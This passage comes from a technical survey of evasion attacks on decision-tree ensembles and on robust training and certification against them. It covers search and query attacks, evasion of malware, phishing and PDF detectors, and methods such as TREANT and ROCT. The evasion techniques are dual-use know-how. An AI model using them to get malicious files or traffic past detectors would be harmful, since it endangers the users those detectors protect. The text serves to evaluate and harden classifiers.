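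They also tried two other kinds of neighbourhood. One allowed only a single feature to leave its current interval. The other allowed a move to any leaf of any tree, and ran the whole model to see which leaves the input then reached in the other trees. The table shows the average L2 distance of the evasions and the time per input:

| Dataset | One feature at a time | One leaf at a time | Any leaf, with a full model run |
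|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.229 (0.07 s) | 0.108 (0.11 s) | 0.081 (2.4 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.181 (0.06 s) | 0.096 (0.22 s) | 0.080 (3.9 s) |
| HIGGS | 0.011 (0.02 s) | 0.009 (0.03 s) | 0.008 (3.2 s) |

On MNIST, restricting the search to one feature at a time more than doubled the distance, so changing several features together matters in trained models as well as in constructed examples.

### What the stopping rule guarantees

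When the search stops, no evading neighbour is closer to the original input. Zhang and colleagues prove the somewhat stronger result that no valid combination of the leaves appearing in closer neighbours gives a closer evasion, even when some of those neighbours don't evade the model.

To see why, suppose that an evasion needs a score below 0 and the current score is −1. Two leaf switches each bring the input closer, and they raise the score by 0.4 and 0.5. Making both gives −0.1, which is still an evasion. The first switch alone gives −0.6, so the search would have made it instead of stopping. In general, if several switches together still evade the model, the one that gives the lowest score also does so on its own.

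The search can still miss a closer evasion if reaching it requires a switch that doesn't bring the input closer by itself. For example, an attacker might need to move one feature further from its original value to lower the score enough that two others can return to theirs. On HIGGS, with 300 trees, the final tuple typically differed from the exact optimum in 23 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that allowing eight leaves to switch at once would probably have been enough to reach the optimum for half the inputs.

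To reduce this problem, the full attack starts from 20 random misclassified inputs and keeps the best result. When it gets stuck, it also makes up to 300 random alterations in search of a closer evasion.

### Speed and distance against the exact solver

Zhang and colleagues compared their full attack with the integer program on boosted trees under L-infinity, using 20 processor threads for each:

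| Dataset | Distance relative to the optimum | Time for the attack | Time for the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| Webspam | 1.25 | 0.051 s | 27.5 s |
| Covtype | 1.14 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| MNIST | 2.07 | 0.237 s | 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.15 | 0.370 s | 15 min |
| HIGGS | 1.00 | 0.036 s | 52 min |

The attack was thousands of times faster on the larger models, but on the two image datasets it made them look about twice as robust as they were. It did better on random forests, where its average L2 distance was at most 7% above the optimum on all nine datasets.

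Even without an exact solver, an attack and a certificate together can show how much uncertainty remains. On MNIST, the attack found evasions at an average distance of 0.029, and the clique-based bounds certified 0.011 in about nine seconds. The exact value was 0.014, so most of the gap came from the attack. On HIGGS, the attack matched the exact value of 0.004, but the bound certified only 0.002.

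These experiments covered L1, L2 and L-infinity. For binary features, L1 is the number of flips, so the method applies directly. Numerical features are harder under L0, because moving a feature partway back doesn't reduce the number of changes. The search could stop before any feature returns to its original value, unless it used a second distance to break ties. Zhang and colleagues already use L2 to break ties between tuples under L1 or L-infinity.

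### Reusing earlier evasions

A defender who tests one model on thousands of inputs can use the first few attacks to speed up the rest. The pruning method in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, described earlier for the integer program, counts how often earlier evasions changed each feature and uses those counts to select which features to hold fixed.

The program uses a statistical test to choose how many features to keep. It first attacks 100 inputs, counts how often each feature is changed, and keeps the 5% of features changed most often. It then attacks another 100 inputs and checks how often the pruned model has no evasion although the full model has one. If the test doesn't show with 90% confidence that this happens less than 25% of the time, the program repeats it with 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the features. If all the tests fail, it keeps 40%. On average, it kept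 17%.

The experiments used the integer program and Veritas, the search that extends the most promising leaf tuple, on ten datasets. The models were boosted trees, ordinary random forests and forests trained to resist attacks, each with up to 50 trees. Searching only the pruned model was 9 times as fast on average and up to 36 times as fast. (The average of 7.7 given earlier comes from a preliminary version of the paper, which left out the forests trained to resist attacks.) The pruned search missed evasions for 7.5% of inputs on average and 17.1% in the worst case.

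The mixed version falls back on the full model when the pruned search fails or takes too long. It did so for 10.5% of inputs and was 4 times as fast on average. For example, the integer program took 25.7 minutes to attack 10,000 inputs to a random forest on Covtype. The pruned version was 11 times as fast, and the mixed version was 3.7 times as fast.

The mixed version correctly determines whether an evasion exists within the budget, as long as the full search doesn't run out of time. It can still overestimate the size of the smallest evasion, because if the pruned model has an evasion, the program returns it without checking whether changing one of the fixed features would give a closer evasion.

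The speed-ups apply to L-infinity and to datasets with many features. They were inconsistent on datasets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features. Pruning doesn't depend on which distance is used, so the method also works under L0, but the experiments don't show how much time it would save there.

### Choosing an attack

All of these attacks need the complete model. Failing to find an evasion does not certify the input as robust, except when the mixed search falls back on an exact solver and that solver finishes.

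| Attack | Starting information | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with symbolic prediction | The original input | None; it may stall or make unnecessary changes | O(\|f\| log \|f\|) per change |
| Tree-walking attack | The original input and its leaf | An evasion of a single tree if one exists, not necessarily the smallest | At most about one visit per node |
| Leaf-tuple search | The original input and a misclassified one | No closer evasion one leaf away | Under 0.4 s per input in the tests above |
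| Pruned search | Evasions of the same model for other inputs | None; it missed 7.5% of evasions on average | 9 times as fast as the full search on average |
| Mixed search | The same | An evasion whenever the full search finds one | 4 times as fast as the full search on average |

For a single tree, the exact walk is better than any of these attacks. For an ensemble with numerical features, greedy search is the only one designed for L0, a limit on how many features change. Leaf-tuple search suits the other distances. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* describes Veritas as the fastest approximate attack on tree ensembles, so it is the natural choice for finding any evasion within a fixed budget.

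## Attacks by queries alone, and whether the altered input can exist

An attacker often has no access to the trees and can only query a service, which returns a score or a class for each input submitted. The attacker can still use these queries to search for an evasion, but the search is harder because the model's output is constant on every leaf box.

### Searching without seeing the trees

Some query attacks imitate gradient descent. They estimate the slope for a feature by changing it slightly and dividing the change in score by the size of the step. Suppose a model tests whether x1 is above 7.5, and the input has x1 = 5. Raising x1 to 5.01 leaves the score unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. If no feature is within a step of a threshold, every estimate is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. If x1 is 7.495 instead, the same step crosses the threshold, and a score change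 of 0.3 gives an estimated slope of 30, although raising x1 further may gain nothing.

Random search avoids this problem by taking large steps. The attacker tries a random change of any size within the limit, keeps it if the score improves, and tries again. A step of 3 moves x1 from 5 past the threshold, even if the score is flat in between.

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can find the boundary between classes by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. If the input is malicious at x1 = 5 and harmless at x1 = 13, the attacker queries the midpoint, 9, which is harmless, then 7, which is malicious, and continues between 7 and 9. Ten queries narrow the gap from 8 to less than 0.01. Small random steps from the boundary land in both classes, and the average of the steps that land in the harmless class points toward the harmless side.

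Neither method shows how much closer an evasion might be. In the L-infinity tests of Chen and colleagues described earlier, the label-only attack greatly overestimated the smallest distance for some ordinary boosted trees. The error was smaller on models trained to resist attacks:

| Dataset | Training | Found by queries | Exact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.070 | 0.011 | 6.4 |
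| MNIST | Robust | 0.367 | 0.264 | 1.4 |
| Webspam | Ordinary | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 35.5 |
| Webspam | Robust | 0.048 | 0.015 | 3.2 |
| Breast-cancer | Ordinary | 0.221 | 0.210 | 1.1 |
| Breast-cancer | Robust | 0.404 | 0.400 | 1.0 |

The attack's results suggest that robust training made the MNIST model about 5 times as robust, but the exact distances, averaged over only 50 images, show a 24-fold improvement. On Webspam, the improvement is 1.8-fold when measured with the attack and 20-fold with the exact solver. A query attack can therefore give a misleading estimate of how much a defence helps, even when the same attack is used on both models.

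### Phishing pages and network traffic

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compared three query attacks on random forests and XGBoost models. ZOO estimates slopes from the model's scores, Square Attack uses scores to guide a random search, and HopSkipJump searches for the boundary using only the predicted class. The limit on changes was again L-infinity, ranging from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations per feature. The paper's robustness index is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over that range.

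| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |

ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost for phishing, even though it used 980 queries per input at each limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. ZOO also had almost no effect on two further traffic datasets, where XGBoost's index was at least 0.97 under ZOO and at most 0.46 under Square Attack.

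The forests in the table had trees up to 12 levels deep, compared with 6 for XGBoost, so ZOO may have succeeded more often against forests simply because a small step could cross more thresholds. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the difference to the forests' smoother output, but a forest's output is also constant within each box of the input space.

They also retrained the models on data that included copies altered by Square Attack, a quarter as many as there were examples in the original training set. XGBoost's index on phishing rose from 0.372 (slightly different from the value in the table) to 0.755, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. The forest's index on the same data fell from 0.769 to 0.720. These figures come from the same short attack that produced the training copies, and an exact solver might find evasions it missed.

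The L-infinity limit also suits the phishing data poorly, because many of the features take only two or three values. A binary feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so flipping it moves it by at least two standard deviations, and a limit of 0.30 rules out every flip. The attack can still move such a feature part of the way, for example from 1 to 0.85. If a threshold lies between those values, the test's result changes, although no web page could have the value 0.85. Impossible inputs make a model look weaker than it is, while a short search makes it look stronger, so the index is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to real attackers.

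Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, dealt with the flat regions differently. They queried each model for its probabilities, trained a small neural network to imitate those probabilities, and ran a gradient attack on that network. They then tested the altered inputs on the original model. The targets were XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which are pretrained neural networks that take labelled rows as part of their input. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows of network traffic, and the results are averages over five runs.

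As a control, Nassiri and colleagues added random noise within the same L-infinity limit. At the largest limit, 0.50 standard deviations, the attack changed XGBoost's prediction for 64.7% of the correctly classified inputs from N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, while noise changed it for 26.1%. The comparison favours the attack somewhat, because the noise moves each feature by half the limit on average, while the attack can move every feature by the full limit.

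The comparison with noise matters most for TabICL on the other dataset, CIC-IDS2017. At a limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 35.1 percentage points more inputs than noise did, but at 0.50 the difference was only 0.6 points, so the high success rate there shows that TabICL is sensitive to almost any change of that size. On N-BaIoT, the attack's largest advantage over noise was similar for all three models (51 to 54 points), but it occurred at a limit of 0.10 for XGBoost, 0.30 for TabPFN-2.5 and 0.50 for TabICL.

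None of these experiments limits the number of changed features. Random search can be much less efficient under such a limit. In the toy detector, only one of the six possible pairs of flips evades detection from (1,1,1,1), so a random guess succeeds one time in six. If only one pair of pixels worked in a 784-pixel image, the chance would be one in 306,936. The model's scores would help the search only if one of the two flips changed the score on its own.

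### Changes that are forbidden, one-way or expensive

An attack on feature values produces a row of numbers, and the attacker still needs a web page, a loan application or a program that has those numbers. A small change to the single-tree recursion covers the simplest restrictions. Let c be the cost of moving the tested feature to the other side of the threshold. The cheapest evasion from node u then costs

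m(u) = min{ m(same child), c + m(other child) }.

If the attacker can't change the feature, c is infinite. If the feature can only increase, c is infinite for inputs that are already above the threshold. For the worst score within a budget b, the second term becomes V(other child, b − c), and the program uses it only if c is at most b. As before, this assumes that no path tests a feature twice. If one does, the program has to track each feature's interval and count the permitted move into it with the lowest c.

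One-way changes are common in malware. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, note that most attacks on real PDF files only insert content, so that the malicious code keeps working. An attacker who can only add traits can never get a malicious app past the toy detector. Both harmless leaves require x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, but every malicious app has at least one of these features set to 1, and adding traits can't change that feature back to 0.

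Unequal costs make an ensemble of stumps harder to analyse, because they lead to the same knapsack problem as an L1 or L2 limit. They don't make a single tree harder to analyse, because the cost of reaching a leaf is just a sum.

### One category in three columns

Switching an item's category flips two yes-or-no columns but should count as one change. With one column each for categories A, B and C, an item in A is (1,0,0) and one in B is (0,1,0). Flipping only one column of (1,0,0) gives (0,0,0), (1,1,0) or (1,0,1), none of which represents a category.

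Counting each flipped column as a separate change can overstate a tree's robustness. Suppose a tree first tests the A column and outputs 0.9 if it is 1. Otherwise it tests the B column and outputs 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C. For an item in category A and a budget of one change, the recursion returns a worst score of 0.7, because reaching 0.2 takes two flips. But moving the item from A to B is one real-world change, and it lowers the score to 0.2.

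In an ensemble, the opposite error is also possible. Suppose one stump gives 1 if the A column is 1 and 3 otherwise, and another gives −2 if the B column is 1 and 1 otherwise. The attacker wants a negative total:

| Columns | Category | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | A | 2 |
| (0,1,0) | B | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | C | 4 |
| (1,1,0) | None | −1 |

A program that treats the columns separately reports an evasion with one flip, but no real item has a negative score.

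To fix the recursion, the program keeps a list of the categories that the path still allows. It counts one change when the path rules out the item's own category, and abandons the branch if the list is empty. In the tree above, failing the A test leaves B and C and counts as one change. Passing the B test then leaves only B and adds no further changes.

### Columns computed from other columns

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from network traffic, where the total number of bytes equals the number of connections times the bytes per connection. A record with 10 connections of 500 bytes each must have a total of 5,000 bytes. Changing any one of these three numbers alone gives a record that no traffic could produce.

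Some leaves may then be unreachable. Suppose a leaf requires at most 10 connections, at most 500 bytes per connection and more than 6,000 bytes in total. The original record fails only the last condition, so the recursion counts one change. But the first two conditions allow at most 5,000 bytes, so no real record can reach this leaf.

The recursion can't detect this conflict at any single test, because it involves three features. The program has to visit each leaf, collect its intervals and check whether they contain a possible record. For a product of positive numbers, it only needs to multiply the two factors' lower ends together, do the same with their upper ends, and check whether the resulting interval overlaps the interval for the total. General checks can be much harder, and Artelt and colleagues' hardness result for plausibility checks shows that no fast method is likely to handle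 them all.

### Rules with conditions and costs

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a list of rules and a total budget. Each rule names a feature, the range of values in which the rule applies, the range of amounts the attacker may add, and a cost. The attacker can use the rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out. An L0 attacker is a special case with one rule per feature, where each rule applies to all values, allows any change and has a cost of 1.

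For census data, one rule lets a divorced person claim never to have married, which uses 1 unit of the attacker's budget. Lowering the education level by one step uses 20 units, adding up to $2,000 to capital gains uses 50, and adding up to four working hours per week uses 100. With the largest budget, 120 units, an attacker could add $4,000 in capital gains and lower the education level by one step.

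These restrictions don't necessarily protect a model. In tests on wine data, ordinary forests and boosted trees classified almost at random when the attacker had half of the largest budget. Calzavara and colleagues had chosen the features in the rules partly for their importance to the predictions, so an attacker who could change only less important features might do less damage.

*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, a later paper by Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, gives a small example with two rules and a budget of 10. The tree returns +1 if x2 > 10 or x1 ≤ 5, and −1 otherwise. The input (6,8) gets −1, and the attacker wants +1.

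| Feature | Values to which the rule applies | Permitted change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 to 10 | Lower by up to 1 | 5 |
| x2 | 5 to 10 | Raise by up to 1 | 4 |

Raising x2 from 8 to above 10 takes three uses of its rule and costs 12, which is over budget. Lowering x1 from 6 to 5 takes one use and costs 5. The recursion therefore gives min{5, 12} = 5, and the attack succeeds.

Each rule's condition and effect concern the same single feature, so the costs for different features add up. With one rule per feature, a program can find the exact answer for a single tree by computing how many times the attacker has to use each rule to reach each leaf. TREANT's training procedure also adds up costs along a path and never tests an attackable feature twice on the same path.

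### Certification by program analysis

Some attackers don't fit such rules, for example one who can change a feature only when another feature has a certain value. Calzavara and colleagues therefore allow any computer program as a model of the attacker. Their tool, TreeCert, translates the tree into nested "if" statements. In their experiments, the attacker is still a list of rules, which TreeCert translates into a loop that picks a rule at random, applies it if the budget allows, and either continues or stops.

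Running this program would test only one sequence of changes at a time. TreeCert instead uses abstract interpretation, which follows a set of inequalities that every possible run must satisfy. In the example, let n1 and n2 be the numbers of times that the attacker uses the two rules. The inequalities are then:

- x1 is between 6 − n1 and 6;
- x2 is between 8 and 8 + n2;
- 5n1 + 4n2 ≤ 10.

Raising x2 above 10 requires n2 to be at least 3, which violates the last inequality. But lowering x1 to 5 requires only n1 = 1, so a leaf with class +1 may be reachable, and TreeCert doesn't certify the input.

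The method is sound because the inequalities cover every real attack. It isn't complete, because the inequalities may also allow combinations that no sequence of changes can produce. In tests on single trees for census, house-price and wine data, TreeCert certified at least 97% of the safe inputs. With the largest attack budget on the wine data, the true error rate under attack was 38%, and TreeCert's upper bound was 40%.

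Each analysis took less than an hour, while listing all the relevant attacks on the census tree with a budget of 100 took more than 12 hours. This comparison overstates the need for approximation, because each rule in these experiments changes one feature, and the exact leaf-by-leaf method could have handled such rules. Program analysis is more useful for attackers with more complicated conditions. Calzavara and colleagues left tree ensembles to future work.

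### From feature values to real files

Writing down every constraint on a working file is hard. An attacker can instead edit real files, run them in an isolated system called a sandbox to check that they still do harm, and query the detector. This guarantees that the altered input exists, but it is slow. In the Windows malware experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack of this kind took 45 seconds per example, while a gradient attack on feature values took 0.002 seconds.

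Defenders would therefore like to train on altered feature values and be protected against altered files. Tong and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDFs. Their main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file, using the detector's scores to choose which versions to develop further. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML found no evasion:

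| Detector | Features | No retraining | Retrained on altered feature values | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 binary | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 961 binary | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate | 135 numerical | 2 | 100 | not tested | 96 |
| PDFRate, binary version | 135 binary | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

SL2013 and Hidost use the file's internal structure, while PDFRate uses its content and metadata. All four models were support vector machines, so the results are better evidence about the choice of features than about trees.

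A conserved feature is one that the attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function. SL2013 has only eight conserved features and Hidost has seven, but forbidding changes to them during retraining made a large difference. In the tree recursion, this corresponds to giving those features an infinite cost.

However, an infinite cost can be a mistake. Tong and colleagues also wrote tags such as "/JavaScript" as hexadecimal codes, which PDF readers decode but PDFRate's feature extractor did not. This changed the extracted features without removing the malicious code, and a detector that used only PDFRate's four conserved features then caught none of the files.

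Training on real files has its own weakness. The structure-based detectors retrained on EvadeML's files did very badly against MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add. The versions retrained on feature values with conserved features fixed withstood it completely. (MalGAN produced only feature values here, but adding the corresponding objects to a PDF should be possible.)

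The evidence for retraining on altered feature values is weaker for tree ensembles. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a random forest to detect Windows malware and attacked it with AIMED, which edits real program files. Before retraining, the forest detected 76.25% of the altered files. After retraining on altered feature values, it detected between 75.35% and 76.83%, depending on the attack used to alter them, and four times as many examples didn't help. Retraining on files altered by AIMED raised detection to 95.24%, but the test used only AIMED.

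One of the feature-level attacks satisfied all the constraints that Dyrmishi and colleagues had written down, but training on its examples was no more useful than training on examples from the others. The feature-level attacks made much smaller changes than AIMED, and in different directions. For a neural network that detects botnet traffic, however, training on examples that all broke the constraints gave complete protection against an attack that obeyed them. Both attacks on that network relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

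AIMED also shows a problem with counting changed features. It made ten edits to each file, which changed at least 266 of the 24,222 features, the same 266 in every file. A certificate for ten feature changes would cover such a file only if the model tested at most ten of the changed features.

For attacks like this, the budget should count edits. Suppose each kind of edit lets the attacker change any of the features in a certain group. The minimum number of edits needed to reach a leaf is then the smallest number of groups that together contain every feature in conflict with the leaf's path. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete in general, so even a single tree can be hard to analyse. But a path with ten tests has at most ten conflicting features, which have at most 1,024 subsets, so a program can solve the problem exactly at each leaf.

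## Training trees against the worst case

Robust training aims to solve the min-max problem described earlier by finding the tree with the lowest total penalty, or loss, after the attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each training example. Ordinary training is the special case in which the attacker can change nothing. Even then, finding the best tree is NP-complete, so most methods grow a tree greedily, one split at a time.

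### One split, with and without an attacker

Suppose six apps have two numerical features, and the attacker can move each feature by up to 1.

| App | x1 | x2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 1 | Harmless |
| B | 4.6 | 2 | Harmless |
| C | 4.7 | 8 | Harmless |
| D | 5.3 | 7 | Malicious |
| E | 5.4 | 8 | Malicious |
| F | 5.6 | 9 | Malicious |

Ordinary training splits at x1 ≤ 5, which classifies all six apps correctly. But every app is within 0.6 of that threshold, so the attacker can push each one to the wrong side, and the worst-case accuracy is zero. The best robust split is x2 ≤ 4.5. It misclassifies C, but every app is at least 2.5 from the threshold, so its accuracy is five out of six with or without an attacker.

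*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with ten points. The best ordinary split classifies 80% of them correctly without an attack but none under attack, while another split classifies 70% correctly in both cases.

### Scoring a split under attack

For any candidate split, some examples always go left, some always go right, and the rest are close enough to the threshold that the attacker can choose their side. With 20 such examples, the attacker can divide them between the two sides in about a million ways, and the program has to score many candidate splits at every node.

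Chen and colleagues define the robust score of a split as its lowest score over all these arrangements. For boosted trees, they estimate it from only four: leave every example where it is, move all the ambiguous ones left, move them all right, or swap the sides of all of them. The estimate takes constant time per split but can miss the worst arrangement. Suppose four harmless apps always go left, four malicious ones always go right, and four of each class are ambiguous and currently on the left. All four arrangements leave one side with a single class, so the split looks useful. But if an attacker moves only the four ambiguous harmless apps, both sides have the same mix of classes and the split carries no information.

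The shortcut still helped in practice. On the diabetes data, the average L-infinity distance to the nearest evasion, measured with an exact solver, rose from 0.047 to 0.114, and accuracy rose slightly. On cod-rna, which has eight features, the distance rose less, from 0.034 to 0.054, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

TREANT, the training method whose rule-based attacker appeared in the previous section, avoids the explosion of arrangements by fixing the two leaf scores before the attacker moves. Each ambiguous example then simply goes to the leaf where its loss is larger, whatever the others do. For a given feature and threshold, the program minimizes

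Suppose a split gives score a to examples that go left and score b to examples that go right. An example is ambiguous if the attacker can send it to either side. The worst-case loss of the split is the sum of the losses of the certain-left examples at a, the losses of the certain-right examples at b, and, for each ambiguous example, the larger of its losses at a and at b.

This is a convex function of a and b for the usual losses, so a numerical solver can find its minimum. The scores that Chen and colleagues use assume that the leaf values are fitted after the attack, but a real attacker sees the leaf values before attacking.

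### When a later split helps the attacker

Even an exact choice at each split can turn out to be a bad one as the tree grows, because new leaves give the attacker new options. Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven examples whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split puts the first three on the left, and the attacker can move only the example with target 0 across the threshold. The loss is the sum of squared errors.

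| Tree | Leaf scores | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 and 2 | 5 |
| Same split, scores chosen for the attack | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Right leaf split again | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right leaf split again, with a constraint | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the attacker does best by moving the example to the right, where its loss is 2.56. The next split lowers that loss to 1, so the attacker leaves the example on the left instead, where the loss is 2.25. The worst-case loss goes up, even though the split was supposed to improve the tree. TREANT therefore adds a constraint that the attacker's earlier choice must remain a best choice. Raising the new leaf's score from 1 to 1.5 makes the loss 2.25 on both sides, and the total falls to 3.

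Calzavara and colleagues report that TREANT's ensembles had an AUC roughly 10% to 20% higher against the strongest attacker than ensembles trained with earlier methods. They also found that trees trained with the four-arrangement shortcut were easy to evade under their rules for the attacker, which differ from the L-infinity limit the shortcut was designed for.

### Boosting against a guaranteed bound

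Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train the whole ensemble against the attacker. For stumps under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change each feature independently, so the worst-case score is the sum of the worst cases for each feature. Their method can find the best next stump exactly because it can compute the ensemble's exact worst-case loss with a new stump added, and that loss is convex in the stump's two scores.

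Deeper trees share features, which makes the exact loss hard to compute. The program instead adds up the trees' separate worst cases, which gives the rough bound from the section on certificates, and minimizes the loss at that bound. It prunes each new tree so that adding it always improves the bound on the training data.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that boosted trees of depth 4 misclassify under the best possible attack, as computed by an exact solver. The models in the second column were trained on equal numbers of original examples and copies altered by a random search.

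| Dataset and L-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Altered copies | Robust splitting | Bound on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer, 0.3 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Cod-rna, 0.025 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6, 0.3 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes, 0.1 | 99.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |

Training against the bound also made it nearly exact. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the bound was 4.1% for the robust model, where the true value was 3.8%, and 100% for the ordinary model, where the true value was 89.6%. A defender who trains this way can therefore certify most inputs without a slow solver.

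The robustness comes from where the trained model places its thresholds. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and the robust model almost always places its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where changing such a pixel by 0.3 can't cross them. The ordinary model often places them close to 0 or 1. But an attacker with an L0 budget can change a pixel from 0 to 1, which crosses every threshold in between.

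### Robust to which changes?

The first attempt to harden a tree ensemble, adversarial boosting by Kantchelian and colleagues, showed that robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. Each round attacks every training image with the fast greedy search, which may change up to 28 pixels, and trains the next tree on both the original and altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced 11 million altered images. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, and evading the model required changing more pixels than before. But the hardened model was easier to evade than the ordinary one when the changes were measured by L1, L2 or L-infinity distance.

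Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees are a weak point because they are trained before the later altered images exist. That can't fully explain why the model improved under L0 and got worse under everything else. Another plausible reason is that withstanding 28 arbitrary changes requires spreading the score over many pixels, which helps an attacker who can change all of them slightly.

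On the same two digits, with the same number and depth of trees, the exact L-infinity distance was 0.064 for an ordinary model and 0.315 for one trained with robust splitting. Chen and colleagues also report gains under L1 and L2, but they didn't test L0.

Wang and colleagues extended provably robust boosting to other Lp limits. Under L1 or L2, the features share one limit, so their program tracks how much of it each example has left along a path. They also start with a small limit and raise it during training, because with a large limit from the start, the first stumps can't withstand the attack and later ones have little to build on.

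The next table shows the errors of their stump ensembles. The L1 limit is 1.0 and the L-infinity limit is 0.3 for both datasets.

| Dataset | Trained for | Error without attack | Error under L1 | Error under L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | No attack | 0.73% | 95.62% | 88.32% |
| Breast-cancer | L-infinity | 4.37% | 99.27% | 10.94% |
| Breast-cancer | L1 | 1.46% | 35.77% | 17.51% |
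| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | No attack | 2.81% | 99.49% | 100% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | L-infinity | 3.91% | 44.22% | 8.69% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | L1 | 7.73% | 33.46% | 15.28% |

On the breast-cancer data, training for L-infinity removed most of the errors under L-infinity and slightly increased those under L1. The L1 results also give a bound for L0 attacks that change one feature, because an L1 limit of 1.0 allows any change to a single feature if every feature stays between 0 and 1. The L1-trained breast-cancer model therefore classifies at least 64% of the inputs correctly whichever feature the attacker changes. In the earlier L0 test, the L-infinity-trained stumps withstood such a change on less than 5% of inputs.

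A defender should therefore choose a distance that matches what the attacker can do, and train and test with it. A good score under L-infinity is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can rewrite a few features.

### The best possible robust tree

Greedy methods can fail when no single split helps. Suppose the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is high. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both classes equally common on each side, although a two-level tree separates them perfectly. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2022) use data like this to show that TREANT and their earlier greedy method, GROOT, can do no better than guessing.

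Their method, ROCT, optimizes all the splits together. It uses the fact that an attack matters only through the leaf it leads to. An example counts as an error if any leaf that the attacker can reach with it has the wrong class, which turns the min-max problem into a single minimization:

1. For each example and each test, one variable records whether the altered example can go left, and another whether it can go right. Both can be 1.
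2. If both variables allow every step on the way to a leaf, the example can reach that leaf.
3. If that leaf's class is wrong, an error variable for the example must be 1.
4. The solver chooses the features, thresholds and leaf classes that minimize the number of errors.

An integer program or a MaxSAT solver can solve this problem, but the number of constraints doubles with each level of the tree. Vos and Verwer could prove their trees optimal only up to depth 2 on most of their eight datasets, and up to depth 4 on some.

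GROOT's greedy training did nearly as well as ROCT's solver in this comparison. With 30 minutes per tree, the best version of ROCT, which started from GROOT's tree, averaged 73.5% accuracy under attack, and GROOT averaged 72.6%. An ordinary tree averaged 38.8%. TREANT averaged 69.2%, partly because timeouts counted as constant predictions. On the training data, GROOT usually came within 5% of the best tree the solver found.

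| Method | Attacker | What training minimizes | Guarantee on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust splitting | L-infinity | Loss, with each split scored on four arrangements | None |
| TREANT | Rules with a budget | Exact worst-case loss, one split at a time | Each split lowers the worst-case loss |
| Robust boosting, stumps | L-infinity | Exact worst-case loss of the ensemble | The best next stump |
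| Robust boosting, trees | L-infinity | Upper bound on that loss | Each tree lowers the bound |
| Its extension | Lp | Upper bound that allows for a shared limit | The bound covers every allowed attack |
| ROCT | A separate limit for each feature | Number of errors under attack | The best tree of a given depth, if the solver finishes |

### Forests built for a budget of changes

Greedy robust training has a basic problem with an L0 attacker who can change any feature. With a budget of one, the attacker can send any example to either side of any first split. Each example's worst-case loss is then at least its loss at the left leaf, so a single leaf with the left leaf's score would do at least as well as the split. TREANT would therefore stop before making any split.

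Protection against such an attacker requires several features that carry similar information. If x1, x2 and x3 all usually match the class, then when all three agree, flipping any one of them doesn't change their majority vote. Calzavara and colleagues build this redundancy into their feature-partitioned forests. For an attacker who can change b features, they randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 groups of about equal size and train one tree on each group.

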